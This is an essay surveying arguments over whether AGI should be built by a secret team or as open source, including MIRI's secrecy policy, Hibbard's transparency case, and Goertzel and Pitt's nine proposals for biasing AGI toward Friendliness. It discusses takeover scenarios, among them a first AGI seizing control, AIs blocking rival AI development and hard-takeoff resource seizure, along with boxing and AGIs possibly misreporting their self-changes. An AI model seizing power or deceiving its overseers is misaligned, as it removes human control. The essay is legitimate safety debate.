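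The two sides also disagreed about forks. The defender said that users of an unethical open project can copy the code and make an ethical version. His example was LibreOffice, an office program whose developers had recently split from OpenOffice because they distrusted its new owner, Oracle. The opposing side replied that a fork gives people good software but does not protect them from bad software that someone else runs. The defender thought it would, since people with capable AIs could anticipate attacks and build defences. The LibreOffice example doesn't show who was right, because no version of an office program can attack the users of another. The defender has a good point if people with the same code can keep up with an attacker, but not if the first AGI to launch wins within days, because the ethical fork would then arrive too late.

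### Letting trusted outsiders read the code

The opponent of open code was willing to allow some outside review. Ideally, he wrote, trustworthy people would study the code in a controlled place and be unable to take it away. This would preserve some of the benefit of extra readers without giving anyone a copy to launch.

He immediately objected to his own idea, because inviting inspectors would reveal that the team had an AGI and make it a target for spies and attackers who should not control humanity's future. To avoid this, the team would have to hide its progress as well as its code. Such secrecy would be awkward for an institute that raised money by telling the public what it hoped to do.

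He did not mention that if the team chooses the inspectors, the public still has to trust the team's choice, which is what the critics in the thread objected to. Inspectors who found a serious fault could advise against launching but could not prevent it. They might still catch mistakes the programmers had missed, so supervised inspection addresses worries about competence better than worries about motives.

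### Why the team should be small

A later LessWrong discussion included a warning that secrecy was unlikely to last if too many people were involved, which is one reason to keep the team small. A commenter hoped that researchers who saw signs of a breakthrough would stop, examine it and build in safety features before continuing, and that they would not publish results that reckless groups could copy. Withholding the source code alone would not be enough, because people can sometimes reverse-engineer a finished program.

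Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute and co-wrote its 2010 paper, gave a better reason in 2011. He wrote that one of the main purposes of a small team was to have a group that could abandon a line of research if it could not show that the work was safe. He would look for people who were ready to reconsider, and try to build a culture in which they did. The leaders of an open project can't stop the work in this way, because even if they resign or delete the official copy, other people will still have the code and can continue.

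This is perhaps the most attractive feature of a closed team, but it depends on the team recognising an unsafe design. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, doubted that it could. He said that people in cryptography often prove a system secure and later discover that the proof was wrong or that they had proved the wrong thing. This was still happening after decades of practice, and he thought proving an AGI Friendly would be harder. Shulman had suggested starting with theory, before any code, and with the problems most relevant to Friendliness and least relevant to building an AGI. That would postpone the danger, but a team with a mistaken proof would eventually build the AGI, confident that it was safe.

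### What the institute said it would publish

The Singularity Institute did not present itself as secretive, though both critics and supporters described it that way. In its 2010 paper, it invited outside co-authors and visiting fellows, and proposed that theoretical computer scientists study programs that can modify themselves without changing their goals. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) listed "public-facing research" among the institute's top priorities for the next two years. The institute said in the plan that publishing more would advance its mission directly and make it more credible, which would help it raise money and work with the best researchers.

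In the plan, the institute also promised more openness about itself, including publishing its tax filings and independently audited accounts and adopting a policy to protect whistleblowers. It hoped to solve problems collaboratively on LessWrong, as it had already done in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The plan contains no rule for keeping AGI research private.

The evidence for such a rule comes from what people said about the institute. In the LessWrong discussion of the plan, one supporter wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI, and referred to "the policies of secrecy". Such secrecy is compatible with the plan if the institute meant to publish its safety work and withhold whatever would help people build an AGI.

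Safety research is difficult to separate from work that advances AGI. A critic in the same discussion quoted a recent talk in which Yudkowsky said that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, withholding everything useful for AGI would keep most of the important safety research private too. Another LessWrong commenter had written earlier that any theory good enough to build a Friendly AI could also help somebody build an unfriendly one.

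### What secrecy cost

The critic who quoted the talk asked how the institute would deal with its poor reputation. He said that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research, and that its publications were mostly high-level arguments. The supporter disagreed about the academics and named several who had found the work useful. One was the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered the decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to specialists. The supporter did agree that the institute had big problems, which he said were recruiting and secrecy.

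Secrecy makes recruiting harder, because researchers want to see good results before they join, and an institute that keeps its best results private has little to show. One participant noted that years of blogging by Yudkowsky had apparently not produced one full-time researcher on Friendly AI. The reply was that with enough money the institute could gather a competent team, but that a world-class one was much less certain. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

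Dai also asked the institute to publish the reasoning behind its strategy, so that outsiders could find mistakes and donors could judge it. Muehlhauser said he was working on this, but did not expect much from the general public. He thought he would learn more from an hour each with Bostrom and the researcher Paul Christiano than from four hours writing up his thinking for casual readers. He also worried that readers without enough background would decide the institute was crazy.

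This is a reasonable defence of consulting a few experts, and it applies to code as well as strategy. Dai replied that public discussion of decision theory on LessWrong had produced significant progress, and that some of the people it attracted had become the institute's research associates. Muehlhauser thought strategy was different, because people can rarely tell whether a strategic idea was right. But Dai's example shows that the institute had found useful colleagues by publishing unfinished work, and it would have been hard to know in advance whom to consult in private.

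### From private research to a call for a halt

The argument soon reached OpenAI, an AI company with far more money. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever set it out in an early 2016 email quoted in Willison (2024). He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. In the meantime, he thought sharing was the right policy because it helped with recruitment, the advantage the institute's supporters felt they were losing.

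MIRI, as the institute was by then called, adopted an explicit rule in November 2018 that most of its research results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody deliberately decided to release them. Nate Soares, its executive director, explained that research meant to clarify how minds work might also show people how to build more powerful AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not worry about whether each idea was safe to share. Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on this work and said it was considering a change of strategy. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the ideas were bad or the problem was too hard.

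In 2023 OpenAI published a draft that called for the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely shared. In his comments on the draft, Soares supported sharing the benefits but was much more doubtful about sharing access and governance. A closed project could in principle share what its AGI produced without giving anyone else control of it.

By 2025 MIRI's leaders no longer hoped that a careful private team would build AGI first. In a book published that September, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and called for an international halt. On this view, keeping such a project secret would not make it safe, and nobody should attempt it. MIRI now mainly tries to persuade governments and the public, which requires publishing its arguments.

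MIRI's leaders still have doubts about open release. In testimony to Canadian legislators, available on openparliament.ca, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described models that could help discover new drugs but might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful biological weapon. He asked whether people really wanted such models to be open-source. This concern does not depend on a hard takeoff, since a model far short of AGI might provide such help.

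Some people still think the old plan compares well with the alternatives. In *relitigating the race to build friendly ai*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, one contributor expected somebody to build AGI eventually, whatever anyone did to delay it. The contributor wrote that an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, would have fairer procedures but would probably produce a much worse result than MIRI would have in 2010. In the contributor's view, the laboratory would still ignore safety problems that are hard to explain, its key staff could still seize power, and most of the world would still not have agreed to the risk.

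## The case for open-source AGI

Bill Hibbard worried more about the people in charge of an AGI than about careless strangers finishing one, which was the concern of those who favored a closed team. In *Open Source AI*, his paper for the 2008 Memphis workshop, he noted that people usually picture the danger as machines against humanity, but he thought it was also important to prevent a small group from using AI to become dictators. In a 2016 entry in his list of writings, he said he had long considered the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

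Hibbard expected trouble even from machines that did what their owners wanted. The machines would do every job better than people, so everyone else would be out of work while the owners grew rich. People would also be able to buy extensions to their brains, so their intelligence would depend on what they could afford. The less intelligent would eventually be unable to understand the languages that the most intelligent people and machines used, and would lose any real part in politics. Hibbard thought most people would object to this and would want to change the law and the economy and limit how developers could design AI, and he believed open source would help them do so.

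### AI designers as humanity's agents

Hibbard's argument starts from the division of labour. Modern societies rely on experts, whom he calls agents, to make decisions for others, as officials do for citizens and executives do for shareholders. An agent is corrupt if he serves himself at the expense of the people he represents. The essential tool against corruption is transparency, which means letting those people know the agent's decisions and circumstances.

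The designers of a superhuman AI, and the leaders who control its funding and equipment, would affect everyone. Hibbard concluded that they represent all of humanity, "whether they like it or not". Neither the law nor public opinion recognised this, so these designers and leaders might feel no duty to anyone outside their organisation. Even those who accepted the duty would face intense temptation because the stakes were so high. He therefore wanted law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents and require them to be transparent, including by making the AI's design open source.

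This argument does not depend on the designers being bad people, so a well-meaning team would find it hard to dismiss. But the public would need more than the source code. Someone could read every line of an AI's code without learning that its owner had promised one government the first year of use. Access to the code would still matter, because it might contain a goal that favoured the owner and that the owner would not disclose in an annual report.

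Transparency also works best when people can act on what they learn. No one can vote out an AI's designers the way citizens vote out officials or shareholders replace executives, and forking the code would leave the designers' version running. Hibbard's remedy therefore needs the change in the law as well as open code.

### Checking a design and checking a proof

Hibbard's next argument is about mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that would provably stay Friendly however much it changed itself. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible and sided with the AI researcher Shane Legg, who had debated the question with Yudkowsky on his blog.

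Hibbard's case for openness holds whether or not a design can be proven to stay Friendly. If nobody can prove it, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design. If somebody does produce a proof, it may contain errors, and Hibbard thought mathematicians are best able to find them when the proof is published. Other people would also have to check that the program meets the proof's conditions. For example, a proof might show that an AI's goals are stable as long as only one part of the program can change them. A mathematician could check the reasoning without seeing the code, but someone would have to read the code to discover a second part that also changes the goals.

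This argument is probably the paper's best reply to the Singularity Institute, because it applies even if the institute achieves what it hoped for. A closed team could hire its own checkers, but Wei Dai's experience of faulty security proofs in cryptography suggests it would need a great many. The argument does not answer the objection that anyone who can read the code can also run it.

### Politics, and a question for the institute

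Hibbard's third argument is that openness would make political cooperation easier. He expected a fierce public debate about AI and thought the stakes justified it. An open design would reassure people that they, "and experts they trust", had a part in the decisions. He hoped politicians would listen to bodies such as the American National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering.

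Earlier that year, Hibbard had quoted an account of a talk by the geneticist Craig Venter, who gave about 150 talks a year to prepare the public for new biotechnology. Venter wanted to avoid a repeat of genetically modified crops, a field that, according to the account, had been crippled by irrational opposition and too little transparency and regulation. Hibbard wrote that the same logic applied to AI, and that the public must exercise "collective, democratic control" over it. Public hostility to the crops did follow too little transparency, but that does not show that more transparency would have prevented it, and few people would find source code reassuring unless they trusted somebody who could read it.

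The institute's attitude to politics puzzled Hibbard. It held that developers must design AI under strict constraints to avoid a disaster, yet Hibbard thought its long-time leader, Yudkowsky, had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion. He cited two references for this but quoted neither. He asked, "How are these constraints to be enforced if not by the force of government?" He wondered whether the institute meant to build a Friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react or richer competitors could finish theirs. If so, he could not see why it put so much effort into publicity. He acknowledged that its leadership was becoming more diffuse and mentioned its support for OpenCog.

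Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had been much like the one Hibbard suspected. His chapter on global risk also partly explains how an AI's builders could impose the constraints that matter without a government. If the first AI past a threshold decides the outcome, they only need to finish first. But this gives no reason for anyone else to accept the arrangement.

The same question came up three years later in the comments on *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post by a reader who had examined the institute's tax filings. One commenter linked to the old plan and called it the plan "to steal the singularity". Another answered that any other plan would be insane, or at least only a second choice if stealing seemed impractical. Someone replied by asking whether some other parties might prefer to be consulted.

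### Hibbard's answers to the objections

Hibbard acknowledged that open-source AI might enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful machines. He argued that benign and competent people must therefore build AI faster and better than those people do, and that their "good guy" AIs must then prevent bad ones. He thought AI would very probably appear first in a liberal democracy, since democracies led in science and technology. He believed that a democratic government generally has good intentions if its citizens are informed and engaged, so he considered the main need to be a broad public movement for AI that benefits everyone.

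Hibbard's plan is closer to the institute's than the paper's tone suggests. In both, a good AI arrives early and restrains the others. Hibbard wanted that AI to answer to an elected government, whereas the institute was prepared to rely on a private team.

He answered the fear of a hard takeoff by arguing that progress would be gradual up to human level. People would have plenty of time to get to know conversational machines and household robots, and this would start a real political debate. He claimed that many politicians already knew about the coming singularity and kept quiet for fear of alienating voters, but he cited no evidence. He argued that governments would have time to respond even after a human-level machine existed, because it would still need time to learn from the world. He wrote that democratic governments would win a race based on an open-source design because they controlled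 far more technological resources than any other institution.

A lot depends on that last claim. If everyone has the same design, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers and engineers, so publishing the design is fairly safe if that party is benign and has entered the race. A government that ignored AI until a company was far ahead would not meet the second condition. Hibbard's reasoning resembles Anders Sandberg's 2003 view that publication does little harm if starting an AGI takes a huge effort. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hibbard again stressed that the first human-level AI would require large computing resources.

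The last objection was that the world has arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret. Hibbard replied that those technologies are useful only for killing and harming people. The elites who control them have good reason not to use them, since they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. But an elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would become more powerful. It could also use AI to prevent anyone else from developing AI, whereas nuclear and biological weapons are much less useful for stopping others from developing the same weapons.

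This is a good reason to distrust the people who hold the secret. But secrecy about weapons is also meant to keep them from people who do want to kill, and the argument doesn't address that. If an AI can prevent others from building AI, the first group to have one might stay in charge permanently. Hibbard needs AIs to have this ability, because his "good guy" AIs are supposed to use it against bad ones. But the same ability supports the institute's belief that the first AGI might decide everything, and so supports the case against giving away the design.

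### Evidence from visualisation software

Hibbard's evidence comes from Vis5D and his later visualisation systems, VisAD and Cave5D, which were also open source. He says that openness brought out the best in the people who used and developed them, and that their generosity constantly surprised him. The systems' mailing lists had some foolishness but never a flame war (an exchange of abusive messages). His university department also had a proprietary system, whose community suffered from mistrust and technical problems. He had noticed the same contrast elsewhere, and it was strong enough to change his general political attitudes.

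The experience somewhat supports his claim that openness encourages cooperation. But the people on those lists had chosen to join and wanted much the same thing from the software. They also had little to gain from misusing a program that draws three-dimensional pictures of data, so the absence of misuse is almost no evidence about whether people would misuse AGI. The proprietary system may also have been worse software or had worse managers.

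### Goertzel and Pitt's reasons

In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt made the more modest claim that the open approach was probably preferable. They wrote that they believed this "intuitively" and would not try to argue for it rigorously, and they recognised that there were also arguments on the other side.

They began with a strong scepticism about self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". A small group can mean well and still be wrong about what other people need. They contrasted such groups with the "Global Brain", a kind of collective intelligence that people and computers connected by the Internet are said to form, and thought an open project was ideal for drawing on it.

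They also thought closed code rarely receives as much criticism as public code. If the design is secret too, outside theorists cannot find specific flaws in it and can only discuss in general terms how to make an AGI Friendly. In the LessWrong discussions of the institute, for example, people argued for years about the safety of an AI whose design they had never seen.

They weighed this against the risk that terrorists would fork the code. They observed that much knowledge about dangerous technologies was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it. The reason seemed to be social, since the people who join such groups usually cannot turn published research into working systems. But they admitted that they could not estimate how strong this protection was, or even how safe the world was at the time. The protection might also be weaker against AGI, because someone who wants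 to use a published recipe for a weapon still needs laboratory skills, while a finished AGI would supply skills of its own.

Keeping an AGI secret would not reliably protect it from malevolent people. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that history is full of secret groups that went wrong. Someone may subvert the leaders, an outside power may take the work by force, or a member may defect for money, for power or after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone should take seriously a group's confidence that it was immune to these dangers.

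*SIAI*, a post on the institute's tax filings, reported that the institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. A commenter argued that code is not much harder to steal than money, and that any organisation studying AGI needed security at least equal to that of a laboratory handling the most dangerous germs. One reply said that the institute kept its AI work separate from its other activities, and that people more often accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive about it. Another commenter, who had no connection with the institute, was at least 95 per cent confident that its rules for access to code would be much stricter than those for money. The theft is evidence of poor financial controls, but it is weak evidence about an AGI that the institute had not begun to build.

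Defection and theft make secrecy less valuable without making publication safe. A closed project might leak after five years, while an open one gives everybody a copy immediately. Someone who thinks five years is enough to make the AGI safe could accept everything Goertzel and Pitt say about secret groups and still prefer a closed project. They didn't claim otherwise, and concluded that neither approach would solve every problem.

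### The LessWrong thread of 2011

Commenters on *SIAI* added arguments about how developers would treat one another. One argued, like the defender of open code in 2010, that secrecy makes a disreputable organisation more likely to get far ahead, and pointed to closed products in computing's history that had led to monopolies. The commenter thought the good side had an excellent chance of winning if development was open.

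An opponent objected that bad groups would use what good developers shared and keep their own work secret. The answer was that good developers need to recognise one another in order to cooperate, and that sharing code is a convincing signal because it means giving up something valuable. Under this argument, developers should refuse to work with anyone who does not share, so bad groups would get some free code but no technical help, and would lose more than they gained.

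The signal is less convincing if a developer can easily fake it. A company could publish last year's system to earn goodwill while keeping secret the improvement that put it ahead. Other developers could detect this only if they knew what the company was withholding.

The commenter in the thread also argued that most of the technology could not be kept secret. He or she guessed that about 80 per cent of the technical problem of machine intelligence was inductive inference, or learning from past examples to predict what comes next. Every mobile device would soon use some version of it to predict what people type and to compress files. Bad people would therefore have machine intelligence whatever the institute did, so it was better to limit the damage they could do with it. This was a shrewd guess about the technology, since today's language models learn largely by predicting text. But if everybody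 has most of the solution, the missing part becomes a more valuable secret, and companies have kept many of the strongest language models private.

Another critic was most afraid that the institute would succeed. He described its plan as building, in secret and without outside criticism, an AI that would take over the world. He feared this more than an AI from ordinary developers who took reasonable precautions, because a "Friendly" AI that worked might impose one set of values on the universe forever. He also found it implausible that a team could manage the harder task of building a "Friendly" AI without outside advice while its rivals had plenty.

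Somebody answered with probabilities, which he later said he had exaggerated for effect:

- An AI built by the institute had an 80 per cent chance of being unfriendly.
- An AI built by anybody else had a chance of more than 99 per cent.
- The institute had a 10 per cent chance of being first if it kept its designs secret, and less than 1 per cent if it published them.

On these figures, if somebody builds an AI, the chance that it is Friendly is between 2 and 3 per cent under secrecy and at most about 1.2 per cent under openness. This assumes that publishing the institute's designs would not make other people's AIs safer. If publication raised the others' chance of building a Friendly AI from 1 per cent to 3, a Friendly AI would be slightly more likely under openness than under secrecy. The guesses are too rough to settle the question, but if everyone else is much more likely to be first,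 as these figures imply, a small improvement in the safety of their AIs could outweigh the loss of the institute's lead.

Some commenters looked for a compromise. One suggested publishing a design for Friendliness that anybody's seed AI could use, but thought the design couldn't be separated from the rest of the AI. Another wondered whether the institute could publicly discuss which values an AI should have while keeping quiet about how to make it powerful. A third expected any such discussion to be dishonest, because an institute that needed public support would avoid the unpleasant implications of its ideas.

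These arguments rested on a disagreement about whom to fear. One participant feared bad people less than good people who make mistakes, since the bad ones only want to rule the Earth "for a little while". The advocate of openness thought a machine that worked properly for somebody else was a greater risk to individuals than an accident. Hibbard similarly feared a ruling elite, which explains why he and the institute recommended opposite policies even though they agreed that AI was dangerous.

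### Where the advocates differed

The advocates of openness disagreed about what should keep powerful developers in check. Hibbard relied on democratic government. He wanted the law to recognise a duty to humanity, and he had complained in 2006 that the Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of regulating AI without banning it. Goertzel and Pitt relied on collaboration among many people, which they could begin without waiting for a law. They cited Hibbard as a careful advocate of regulation but asked whether regulation would drive AGI development underground, or to the few countries with looser rules.

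They thought governments were unlikely to stop AGI. Before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AGI was near, nobody would want to give up useful products. Officials would also struggle to tell an ordinary program from a step towards AGI, or to catch a hedge-fund programmer who replaced an approved statistical method with a better learning program. After an AGI Sputnik, some countries would press ahead while others negotiated. An AGI project is also harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test, so a failed ban might leave the work to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics.

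Most of this is an argument against bans, which Hibbard did not want either. A rule requiring companies to publish their designs would still allow useful products. But his proposal has the same detection problem, because a government cannot enforce openness on a laboratory it does not know about.

Goertzel and Pitt's project could benefit from volunteers and criticism even if its rivals worked in secret. Hibbard's argument about agents, however, requires every powerful developer to be open, because one project publishing its code does not protect the public from another that stays secret. His proposal would achieve more if it worked, but it needs a political majority, and probably the agreement of several governments.

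Despite these differences, Hibbard, Goertzel and others published a joint article and petition in 2016 calling for open-source AI and for transparency about how AI works and what people use it for. The broad public movement that Hibbard wanted was slow to appear. The *New York Times* printed a number of his letters over the years, but Hibbard records that it did not publish his opinion piece *We Need AI Transparency* in 2019, and that it and the *Guardian* rejected a similar article in 2023. In June 2025 he added that Dario Amodei was advocating AI transparency. Amodei runs Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private.

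## Proposals for designing and teaching a Friendly open-source AGI

Advocates of open development still had to explain how they would design and train an AGI to treat people well, since publishing its code would not ensure this. Goertzel and Pitt devoted most of their 2012 paper, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, to this problem. They did not believe anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, because they found it implausible that people could be certain how beings far more intelligent than themselves would behave.

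They thought a mathematical proof could conceivably guarantee Friendliness, but saw three obstacles. It would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require an exact definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If the proof depended on the AGI's surroundings, it would also need a formal description of the physical world, for which physicists still lack a complete theory.

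Goertzel and Pitt proposed to bias the odds instead, so that new AGIs would be "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They said the size of the effect seemed impossible to estimate, and they did not try. This leaves a gap in their case. "More likely than not" means a chance above 50 per cent, but a set of measures that raised the chance from 5 per cent to 10 would also bias the odds, and nothing in the paper shows which result to expect. They admitted that none of their nine proposals was particularly well understood:

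1. Build an AGI that can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge people have.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it stable top goals from which it derives its other goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the Global Brain of people and computers.
6. Help people with very different views to reach a deep consensus.
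7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The first four proposals and the one for a community of AGIs are about the machines and their training. The others are about collecting human values and about timing.

### Ethics in six kinds of memory

Goertzel wanted ethics to be part of an AGI's basic design. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a 2014 chapter he wrote with Pennachin, Geisweiller, Pitt and Stephan Bugaj, observes that most works on advanced AI leave ethics to a final summary chapter, if they mention it at all.

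The design starts from the idea that people use several mental abilities when they judge right and wrong. Goertzel matched five kinds of memory with five kinds of ethics in a talk at Yale, which he summarised in the blog post *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy (from my Yale talk...)* (2009). The 2012 paper added a sixth, memory for one's own goals, and named a counterpart in OpenCog for each.

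| Kind of memory | Ethical ability | Counterpart in OpenCog |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar earlier ones | Lessons in which a teacher comments on the program's choices, which it is initially biased to want the teacher to approve |
| Sensorimotor (perceiving and moving) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | A perceptual component that picks up someone's emotional state and brings it to the program's attention |
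| Declarative (facts and statements) | Reasoning about what is right | Ethical statements in the shared knowledge store, which programmers supply or the program learns from its lessons |
| Procedural (how to do things) | Good habits, even without knowing the reasons for them | Routines already evaluated in similar situations, which guide the construction of new ones |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing ethical questions at the right moment | Learned patterns of attention, which fade slowly |
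| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when ends justify means | Explicit goals written in a logic that allows for uncertainty, and implicit goals in habitual patterns of activity |

Goertzel and Pitt argue that an ethically mature mind balances all six. A program with only declarative knowledge might explain why cruelty is wrong but fail to notice that somebody nearby was in pain, while one with only empathy might help whoever showed the most distress, even if others needed help more.

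The correspondences are plausible, but the authors call them intuitive and report no experiments testing them. They also expect other models of the mind to suggest other useful lists. A larger difficulty is that someone can understand ethics without wanting to act ethically. A skilled swindler, for example, can read feelings well, remember what worked on earlier victims and speak eloquently about honesty. The six kinds of memory would let an AGI learn to be good, but whether it did would depend on its teaching and goals.

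### Teaching by stages

Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to use a form of communication suited to each kind of memory. Teachers would depict things, act out scenes, explain in words, demonstrate actions, point to what matters and say what they were trying to do. The teaching would also have to suit the AGI's stage of development. An AGI that had not yet learned to share would get little from a lecture on the nature of justice, because it could not connect the words with anything in its experience.

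The stages come from a paper by Goertzel and Bugaj, *Stages of Ethical Development in Artificial General Intelligence Systems*, which is on the programme of the AGI-08 workshop. Goertzel and Bugaj combined two theories of how people develop morally. Lawrence Kohlberg's concentrates on reasoning about justice, and Carol Gilligan's on empathy and personal relationships. The combined theory has four stages:

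- **Pre-ethical.** The learner shows no consistent concern for the rights, intentions or feelings of others. It usually has some empathy, but erratically.
- **Conventional.** It grasps the Golden Rule, fairness and the idea of law. It empathises more reliably, especially with those who resemble it or whose situation it has experienced.
- **Mature.** It works its principles into a coherent system. It uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and situations, and to decide when to act on empathy.
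- **Enlightened.** It gives up moral certainty and judges each case by both analysis and empathy. It has compassion for all sentient beings, is open to changing its deepest beliefs, and watches itself for relapses.

Goertzel and Bugaj held that a learner reaches maturity by integrating logic with empathy. Goertzel and Pitt extended this idea to the ethics of all six kinds of memory.

The last stage raises a safety problem because an enlightened AGI might revise its deepest ethical beliefs and sometimes break the law on principle. People admire a few historical figures for doing this, but usually in hindsight, once they have found that they agree with those figures. The builders of an AGI would not have that hindsight. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the AGI's top goals to be stable.

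Bugaj and Goertzel argued in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* that teachers would have to behave well themselves, because early AGIs would probably learn by imitation, as children do, and could pick up aggression, greed and hypocrisy from the people around them. Goertzel and Pitt agreed that teachers should follow their own principles but saw some use in their lapses. An inconsistency might point to a subtlety in human ethics that the AGI had missed, and the AGI could ask the teacher about it.

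Bugaj and Goertzel preferred teaching to fixed rules partly because a learning system soon moves away from its starting state. They also thought short rules fail in hard cases. An AGI told never to harm humans, for instance, needs to know what to do when one person attacks another. If the rule lets it defend others but not itself, an attacker can destroy the AGI and then kill the people it was protecting.

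John Gray Cox, of the College of the Atlantic, accepted the aim of biasing the odds but criticised the usual way of teaching ethics. *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (Cox, 2015) describes a class that the philosopher Michael Sandel taught at Harvard. Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient and give the organs to four dying patients. A student suggested taking the organs of one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel found the idea interesting but said it spoiled the point of the example.

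Cox thought teachers should encourage the kind of thinking the student had shown. He noted that Kohlberg had also studied moral development with fixed dilemmas, so Cox's criticism applies to one source of Goertzel and Bugaj's stages. He wanted AGIs to learn negotiation and to treat others as those others wish to be treated. An AGI trained this way would habitually ask people what they want, which is safer than guessing. Cox conceded that it could still develop hostile interests and negotiate as Hitler did with Chamberlain.

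### Stable goals

Goertzel and Pitt thought an AGI's goals should work differently from a person's. People pursue conflicting goals, drop them and often misjudge what they want. They also tend to abuse great power when nobody oversees them. Copying human motivation into a machine might not preserve its good side, because human empathy grows out of bodily experiences such as being held by a parent in infancy. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the counterargument that human brains are known to support at least moderately ethical behaviour, while nobody knows much about the alternatives.

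In this design, programmers give the AGI one or more top goals. The AGI works out subgoals for itself, perhaps with guidance from teachers, and spends a significant share of its activity, though not necessarily all of it, pursuing them. OpenCog also allows spontaneous activity, which it could check for likely harm to its goals. One of the top goals should be to better understand the other top goals and how they relate, so that the AGI can balance two conflicting goals without swinging wildly between them.

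To keep the AGI's goals stable, the designers would connect each one to a network of related concepts. The goal "help people flourish", for example, would be connected to what the AGI knows about health, friendship, freedom and so on, unlike a simple goal such as keeping an energy level above a threshold. If the goal itself disappeared, these concepts might still influence the AGI in a similar way. But Goertzel and Pitt warned that even an explicit goal system does not guarantee that an AGI will pursue its stated goals, because other processes in the system may interfere.

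Their advice on top-level goals differs from Goertzel's earlier view. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) criticised Yudkowsky for making Friendliness to humans the highest goal. Goertzel believed that abstract values were more likely to survive when an AGI rewrote itself, and that kindness to one species was too specific to remain the highest goal. His Novamente system had a PleasureNode, which he wired to respond to the creation of new patterns, a diversity of patterns, and the preservation of useful old ones. Programmers could define these mathematically, but they could not define life or happiness that way, so teachers would have to reward the system when it was among living beings and happy people.

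Goertzel said he was relying on intuition, and he claimed only that the taught values had "at least a prayer of survival". An AGI could satisfy his wired-in values very well without any people, since it could create and preserve varied patterns by studying mathematics or the weather. By 2012 he and Pitt wrote that designers should choose top goals that accord with Friendliness to humans, which brought him closer to Yudkowsky on this point.

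The existing software fell well short of the proposal. OpenCog's test characters had drives from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation, including energy, certainty (the ability to understand and predict the world) and affiliation (the company and attention of others). Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they had not chosen these drives to promote friendliness. A character can satisfy even affiliation, which sounds the most promising, by annoying others to get their attention.

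### Slow self-improvement in company

Goertzel and Pitt did not know whether an AGI could rapidly improve itself, but they thought it sensible to reduce the risk by having it improve itself in isolation as little as possible. The AGI would have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs before changing itself. They called this almost the opposite of "boxing", which means confining an AGI to limit its contact with the outside world.

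Bugaj and Goertzel combined the two ideas by proposing to start with a version whose hardware or software capped its intelligence, and to teach it ethics through contact with people before anyone launched an uncapped one. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, they wanted developers to finish the essential work on ethics before a hard takeoff could begin. They thought only "a truly irresponsible" team would skip this step.

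Consultation works best while people can still understand the changes that the AGI proposes. As the AGI becomes more intelligent, people have to rely more on its own account of what a change will do, and that account may be wrong or dishonest. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that consultation could slow improvement.

### A community of AGIs

Goertzel and Pitt took the idea of a community of AGIs from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. If many AGIs have roughly equal power and similar ethics, the others can correct one that starts to behave badly. To do this well, they need to examine one another's minds. This favours programs that store knowledge explicitly, like Cyc, a huge collection of logical statements about the world. But most AGI researchers doubted that a fully explicit system could become an advanced AGI, and OpenCog mixed explicit knowledge with patterns that are harder to read.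 Its designers planned Psynese, a translation system that would let one copy of OpenCog understand another's thoughts, but they had not yet implemented it.

Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff and changes its ethics at the same time. They added that such a member might have trouble seizing the others' resources before the others responded. The reader who shared the paper on LessWrong, in *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubted that the overall approach would work if there were a hard takeoff, or if the first good AGI program had a lot of spare computing power available to it.

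A community of AGIs might also fail slowly. If all its members run the same code and had the same teachers, they may share a moral blind spot that none of them will notice. More varied AGIs would be better at catching one another's mistakes but would find it harder to read one another's minds.

### A game character learns to share

Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared virtual world. For example, Pip, a character that lives on berries, might find a pile of ten and eat them all while another character, Moss, runs out of energy beside it. The teacher would reproach Pip and explain that Moss needed some of the berries.

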